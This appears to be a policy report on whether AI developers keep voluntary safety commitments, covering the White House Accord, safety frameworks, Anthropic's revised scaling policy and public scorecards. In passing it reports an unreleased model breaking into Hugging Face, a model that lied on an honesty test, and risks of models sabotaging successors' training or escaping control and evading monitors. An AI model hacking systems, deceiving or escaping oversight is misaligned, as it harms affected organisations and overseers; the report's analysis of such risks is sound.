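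Their absence suggests that a list of signatories is not a reliable list of careful companies. Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, scored 73% in the study by Wang and colleagues. Amazon and Meta each scored 67% and Nvidia scored 50%, yet of these four companies only Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord. The scores were nearly two years old by then, but buyers had little evidence that a missing signature meant lower standards.

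In September the companies promised four layers of control but didn't say when they would have them. On 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
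| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company releases it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company says the meeting took place |

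The auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the first report two years later and still have met every deadline. The last commitment is even weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken the commitment.

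A company faces no penalty for missing a date or ignoring the Accord. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it. When asked about misuse of the technology, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could act. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and so would be the natural agency to act on a broken public promise.

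### Does specific wording help?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend regular public reports and promises that fit each company's role. The Accord follows this advice only in part. It now has deadlines, but it places the same duties on Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as on companies whose main business is training models. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the five deadlines is for publishing their findings.

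The auditor's task is also loosely defined. The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't address whether they were designed to do enough. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch only crude attempts by its AI agents to break into other computers. The monitor could miss every subtle attempt and still be operating as intended. A stricter commitment would set the minimum share of staged attacks the monitor must catch and let the auditor stage them.

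The promise that models will not hack into systems is easier to judge because it concerns what the models do. If a signatory's model breaks into another company's network, the developer's controls have failed, regardless of what its documents promise. But outsiders can count these failures only if the victim notices or the developer discloses them. A developer that searches its records carefully will also find more failures than one that does not look. In 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed an incident.

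The scores from 2023 give little evidence that companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones. All 16 companies kept two specific promises, to report what their models could do and to join a forum for sharing safety practices. But at most two showed that they had kept another specific promise, to set up a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal the weights. Results for vague promises were equally uneven. Most companies got credit for advancing AI safety research, two for empowering their trust and safety teams, and none for helping citizens to understand the technology.

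Cost and commercial benefit explain these results better. A company that describes its model's abilities is also advertising the model, and Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage such reports. Every company earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute. Membership costs little compared with red-teaming a model for every danger on a long list, which only two companies showed they had done. This fits the economic argument that developers do more than the law requires when doing so is profitable.

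The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers marked vague promises leniently, which may have raised their scores and hidden some advantage of specific promises. A fairer test would compare differently worded versions of the same promise, each signed by similar companies, but nobody has run one.

Broken promises are easier to see when the wording is specific. Anyone could see that xAI had no finished framework when the Seoul deadline passed, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a company has "advanced" privacy. But seeing the failure helps only if somebody responds to it. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that AI would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

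If the burden of a promise is the better predictor of whether developers keep it, the Accord's signatories will probably meet their December deadlines. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor their models, and any of the six signatories can afford to hire an auditor and publish a roadmap. They have more reason to resist when an auditor asks for access to training records or finds a fault that would delay a release, and the Accord sets no deadline for responding in either case.

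## Did one company's safety framework make its rivals do more?

Governments brought companies together for the pledges of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic hoped that developers would also influence one another, with each company that strengthened its safeguards giving its rivals a reason to strengthen theirs. Anthropic (2026) called this a "race to the top" when it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Safety frameworks are the best available test of the idea because they are public and dated.

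Most large Western developers now have a safety framework, which may suggest that one company's example influenced its rivals. But many published theirs only when a deadline arrived, several attached conditions to their most demanding promises, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework by the end of that year, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other six were xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

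Anthropic takes some credit for its rivals' safety frameworks, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind took eight months. OpenAI plausibly moved quickly because it was imitating Anthropic, but both companies may have been responding to METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, before Anthropic adopted it.

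The Seoul deadline explains the frameworks of February 2025 better than rivalry does, since rivalry alone could have produced them in 2024. Expected European and Californian rules may also have contributed. The timing suggests that most of the pressure on companies to adopt frameworks came from governments. Anthropic's example probably still helped as a model, because the governments in Seoul asked for a kind of document that already existed.

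METR also recorded what each framework contains.

| Element | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

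The central idea of the RSP was the capability threshold, a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. This idea spread widely, and the idea of a pause also spread, at least on paper. But METR's table records whether an element is present, not how strict it is, and the conditions some companies attached to their pauses leave them considerable freedom. Similarly, eleven companies promise to protect their model weights, but Google DeepMind, for example, considers its recommended security levels effective only if the whole frontier field applies them.

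The frameworks that spread deal less with alignment than with misuse. Most of the dangers they cover involve people using a model to make weapons or attack computers. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control by name as threats, though others include related dangers such as a model that copies itself or speeds up AI research. OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, improved in this respect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, praises the framework's prominent treatment of misaligned models used inside the company, but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

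The best evidence that rivals changed their practices comes from Anthropic. To meet its own standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, the company built classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. It switched them on in May 2025 and says that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, and rivals had their own reasons to block such content. If the claim is right, the RSP changed some of rivals' practices as well as what they published, but the changes were in preventing misuse rather than in alignment.

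### Copying a framework and following it

A rival could also publish a framework and then ignore it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges several such breaches. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one at OpenAI and one at xAI that directly concern alignment.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work by itself for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the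 dispute before the release, as an independent certifier would have.

xAI had a more precise rule. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent. A certifier could have required xAI to write the exception into the rule beforehand, when nobody knew which model would need it.

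### Permission to follow rivals down

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) compares clauses in safety frameworks that let a company take its rivals' behaviour into account. These clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards against making weapons, a second company's safeguards may do little good, because a criminal can use the rival's model. Williams and colleagues, who work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found such reasoning, explicit or implied, in six frameworks.

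| Company | When the clause appeared | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, much wider from October 2024 | Lowering required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded in September 2025 | Adjusting security if comparable public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
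| Microsoft | February 2025 | Judging a model by what it adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Counting only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |

Anthropic's original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was wider, and applied if a rival had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Within six months, all five other companies had a clause of their own. They may not have copied Anthropic, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were writing their first frameworks at the time. Even so, clauses that let companies relax their safeguards spread at least as easily as requirements to improve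 them.

OpenAI's clause has the most protections against abuse. It requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share evidence that it is.

Meta's clause, by contrast, could exempt the company from the pause it promises. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the danger. But if Meta and a rival each built a model that could guide a terrorist through the same attack, the attack could happen without Meta's model. On a literal reading, Meta's model would then not be critical, and Meta would not have to stop. Neither would the rival, if it used the same definition. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition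 in practice.

To use any of these clauses properly, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would not add to the total danger. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure might also want to believe that its competitors are careless.

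The argument for relaxing safeguards because rivals have done so is weakest for alignment. A terrorist may need only one unprotected model, so a second might add little danger, although Williams and colleagues point out that two models can be more useful together than either is alone. Each misaligned model, however, adds its own risk of escaping human control. If six companies each ran a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping, there would be a nearly 6% chance that at least one would escape. A company that relaxed its alignment work would therefore add to the danger even if others had already relaxed theirs.

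Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could erode standards. One careless company could prompt the others to lower their safeguards all at once, or a series of small reductions, each defensible by itself, could add up unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

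Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and has no such sentence. It instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

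Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, so the retreat concerns what it will do when models become more dangerous.

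The change also affects alignment. Version 3 adds a category for the risk that a model sabotages the training or testing of its successors. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not do this. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk. It also expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

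Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed the threshold and the duty that came with it. The remaining threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

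In return, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. In a *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, it must assess the overall danger from all its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress. One early goal was to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including misconduct by the models.

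Version 3 also has an appendix on competitors that reverses the old policy's starting point. A comparison for a future highly capable model shows this reversal.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Strong safeguards or a pause | Strong safeguards or a delay, while the lead lasts |
| All those close behind have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards or a pause | Match them or delay |
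| One close behind has weak safeguards | Strong safeguards, with an option to lower them | Its own, more modest plan |
| Their safeguards are unclear | Strong safeguards or a pause | Its own, more modest plan |

The last row matters most, because companies usually know little about each other's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. When it can't tell, version 3 leaves it free to proceed with weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy kept the strong ones in place.

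The appendix contains one promise that could support a race to the top. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own, and if it could introduce the safeguard at a similar or lower cost than the rival. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make the same promise.

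These conditional promises resemble those in the race model of Han and colleagues, but developers in that model could see a breach and punish it. Version 3 has no penalty for a breach beyond embarrassment. A certificate could partly make up for this, because an assessor who inspected several developers could confirm that all of them had strong safeguards and that the condition was therefore met.

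### Was the pause worth keeping?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it says, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It also says that one company may be unable to implement some future safeguards alone, citing RAND's judgement that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

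Another reason is that the old thresholds were less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade them.

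Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, adds that the old policy discouraged honest measurement, because finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though Karnofsky does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements. A heavier penalty for failing a test gives any developer a stronger temptation to design one that its model will pass. This is also a reason to have someone else do the measuring, which would address the temptation without removing the penalty.

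Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but later accepted it, with reservations. They believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release will not have the same effect. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest that it would not keep the promise to pause than to leave that promise in the policy.

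They are less satisfied with the replacement. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information. Anthropic could also have made less demanding promises unconditionally, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals.

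Other critics object to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust, and points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he argued against. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and failed to correct them. This matters for any future certification scheme, because people will have less trust in a developer's promise to obey a certifier if they expect the developer to leave when obeying becomes burdensome.

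Gallagher, by contrast, writes that the RSP failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone. Anthropic's explanation is similar, and Williams and Freund conclude that by this logic the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Anthropic has since made small changes in the other direction. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

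### What the rivals did

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But the largest rivals had already qualified theirs. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to release models with more dangerous abilities if the safeguards were good enough, and added the clause about competitors. Experts disagreed about whether the new framework was better overall.

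In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about security. From the start, Meta's promise to stop development has depended on how it defines a critical model. All of this came before version 3 of Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic's retreat cannot have caused it. That retreat looks more like the most visible step in a wider one that several companies had begun separately.

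On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra, a model in development, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026). By 23 October, OpenAI had described how it would resume frontier training with better defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

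OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the claim that no frontier company is able to stop while others continue. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it. The framework may therefore have done what its supporters hoped. But the pause covered only part of OpenAI's work and followed an embarrassing break-in, which might have forced a halt without any framework. There is also no sign that OpenAI was responding to a rival's higher standard, since Anthropic had dropped its own pause commitment six months earlier.

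OpenAI responded with new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This monitoring would be a good test of Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards. If it catches significantly more misconduct than Anthropic's does, and Anthropic could run it at a similar cost, Anthropic should be making a significant effort to catch up. An outsider would need access to both monitors to know whether the promise applies. OpenAI was also rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework in August, so its current conditions for a pause may change.

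Anthropic's Risk Reports offer another test. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The nearest equivalent since then may be Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October, but it covers only one model, whereas a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released. Google had another reason to write its report, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to produce documents of the same name, so the report is weak evidence that Google was copying Anthropic.

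A closer match came in November, two months after Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on publication and on waiting periods for people who change employers. The speed and resemblance suggest imitation, but OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord, which requires an outside auditor or evaluator, and outside reviewers had just found gaps in its monitoring. As with the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, a rival's example and a government's request came too close together to separate their effects.

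## Do public scorecards change what AI companies do?

Outside graders can put pressure on a developer without waiting for a rival or a government to act first. Two scorecards, one for safety practices and one for openness, have now been through several editions. Both have led companies to answer questions and publish documents, but there is much less evidence that a low grade has made any company change how it trains, tests or monitors its models.

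### How the AI Safety Index works

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Published in July, it rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The domain closest to alignment practices is existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, and its safety research.

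The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

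The third edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight of the same companies and 35 of the same indicators, so the two editions can be compared fairly closely.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
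| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F (0.33) | – |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Existential safety was again the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade there, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

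Some of these changes mean very little. OpenAI dropped a grade because its score slipped by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four reviewers had graded each domain, one of them lowering a single mark from B to C+ would have been enough to cause the drop. Two reviewers also left the panel between editions, and one joined.

Even the larger drops in grades are hard to interpret when a company publishes little. DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D to F, but the reviewers had almost no evidence to go on. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A grade based on so little evidence can change because a reviewer judges missing information more harshly.

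Rising capabilities also make scores harder to compare from year to year. The institute asks its reviewers to apply absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. But a safeguard that was adequate for last year's models may be inadequate for this year's, so a company that keeps the same safeguards may deserve a lower grade. Anthropic's almost unchanged score could therefore mean that it did more than before, or that the reviewers gave little weight to the increased danger of its models.

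### What companies did after a recommendation

Each edition includes recommendations for individual companies, which makes it possible to check what they did next.

| Recommendation in December 2025 | Addressed to | Position in the July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the institute's survey | Meta | Done |
| Complete the institute's survey | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not done |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not done |
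| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not done |
| Make danger thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Recommended again |
| Define what happens when a model crosses a threshold | xAI | Recommended again |

Meta's reply to the survey is the clearest case of a company doing what the graders asked. Its grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+, but some of that improvement may come from the reply itself, because completing the survey is one of the indicators in that domain. Meta had also changed its leadership, and the reviewers noticed a more serious attitude to the risks of advanced AI afterwards. The new leaders might have answered the survey even if the graders hadn't recommended it.

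Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a more likely example of a scorecard changing what a company did. In 2025 the company gave the institute details of the policy and promised to publish it soon. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies that had published their whistleblowing policies. The survey probably helped, since it asks 16 questions on the subject, but Anthropic may already have planned to publish the policy before the survey.

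A published policy doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Meta's unpublished policy scored reasonably well for quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now took part, after little or no interest at first. However, participation did not grow between the last two editions. Five of eight companies replied in 2025 and five of nine in 2026, because Meta joined and xAI stopped.

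The companies mostly followed the recommendations that were easy to carry out. Answering a survey takes staff time, but setting a measurable danger threshold could force a company to delay a profitable model. Companies had also tended to keep the easier of the 2023 White House commitments.

A company that weakens its promises also does not reliably get a lower grade in the Index. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two editions, and one reviewer wrote that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The reviewers gave it credit for detailed definitions and for outside review of its risk reports, which apparently outweighed the dropped commitment. That grade would not discourage a rival from dropping a similar commitment.

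In future editions, it will be even harder to tell whether the scorecard caused a company to change. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before giving staff broad access to it. OpenAI has since strengthened its internal monitoring, but the Hugging Face break-in and the gaps that outside reviewers found are more plausible causes than its C on the scorecard.

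### The graders' own views

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share that concern. The reviewers' expertise is one reason to take the grades seriously. But one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could do excellent safety work and still reject that policy.

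If a panel's membership stays much the same, its strictness explains low grades better than it explains changes in grades. But strictness may also weaken the Index's influence, because a company that considers the graders hostile can dismiss a D as a political disagreement and would then feel little pressure to improve.

After coming last, Mistral objected to the method, telling Axios that the Index penalises developers who release their model weights, which let customers add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some force, because one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from people who retrain it, and this is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework, which it could do without changing how it releases its models.

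### A transparency score that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, uses a more exact method. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the December 2025 edition as the latest.

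| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the 100 indicators from the 2023 edition but asked each company for a report covering every indicator, rather than searching the internet for the information as they had before. They then discussed the scores with each company's staff for several weeks.

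Companies used this process to publish previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44, so direct contact accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Much of the rest could be due to the different mix of companies, or to documents the researchers missed in 2023.

This is the best evidence that an AI scorecard changed what companies did. During the review, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card for the model being scored, and its score rose by 50 points, while OpenAI's rose by one. Some disclosures were also easier than others. The average score for openness about data labour (the people who write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, partly because several companies said they used no outside workers for this. Without those companies,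 it would have been 36%.

By December 2025 the average had fallen back to 41, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies scored both times fell by only six points, from about 55 to 49. Excluding Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, it fell by about two points.

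Even this smaller fall cannot be attributed to secrecy alone, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it deliberately trained into the model in the later stages of training.

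The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped, although Anthropic still discussed its scores at length with the researchers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, probably partly because secretive companies are less willing to write reports.

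Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but disclosed no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. These withdrawals are better evidence of a decline than the average score because they involve the same companies and the same questions. They also show that improvements brought about by a scorecard can be temporary.

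Wang and colleagues found that most signatories of the White House commitments published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say their work prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so comparing their figures doesn't show how large the effect was.

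IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and almost all its disclosures followed the format of examples that the researchers had supplied. Following supplied examples does little harm when the aim is to get information published, but it is a greater danger for a safety index, because a company can copy a sample answer about how it monitors its AI agents without improving the monitoring. A high transparency score is therefore not evidence of good alignment work. Only four of the 13 companies both evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at release.

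### Ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

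Stelling and colleagues argue that detailed ratings can encourage improvement by showing that stricter promises are feasible and by affecting companies' reputations. The 54% figure supports the first claim, since at least one competitor has already adopted each practice behind it. SaferAI's own results show little sign of the reputational effect. Anthropic had scored 35% in an earlier round in 2025, when both it and Google DeepMind scored lower than in October 2024.

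The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Agreement between the two organisations about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had gathered its own evidence.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives a better picture of how the text of these frameworks changed over time. It compared consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs. Seventy-five percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions often omitted the details. Under a strict test, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of improvements.

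The 75% figure may be somewhat too high. Zhu counted a change that was partly stronger and partly weaker as a weakening, and no second person coded the changes independently. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked about a third of the entries individually. Still, the bias would have to be very large for the result to be evidence of general improvement. Several organisations were grading these frameworks over the same period, but companies weakened them anyway. It is unknown whether companies would have weakened them more without the graders.

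### The missing comparison

To judge a scorecard's effect, researchers need to know what the companies would have done without it. The most convincing example comes from facial recognition, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for their analysis. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some groups of people than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three had reduced these gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017.

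The ungraded companies did not improve in the same way, so a general advance in the technology is unlikely to explain the graded companies' improvement. The auditors also measured the products directly, which meant that companies could not get a better result by rewriting a policy.

The Stanford researchers made a similar comparison in 2024. The eight developers they had already scored in 2023 averaged only one point more than the six they were scoring for the first time. If the first edition had changed companies' habits, its subjects should have been further ahead. The direct contact that both groups had in 2024 better explains the high scores. But the comparison may hide some effect of the first edition, because four of the six newcomers released their model weights openly, and such developers tended to score higher anyway. The newcomers could also have read the first edition and prepared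 for the second.

Interviews could provide other evidence. Bommasani and colleagues describe Kogen's 2022 study of a ranking that scored 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. The same approach could test Tegmark's claim about internal discussions at AI companies, especially if employees could explain which decisions changed and who had cited the Index.

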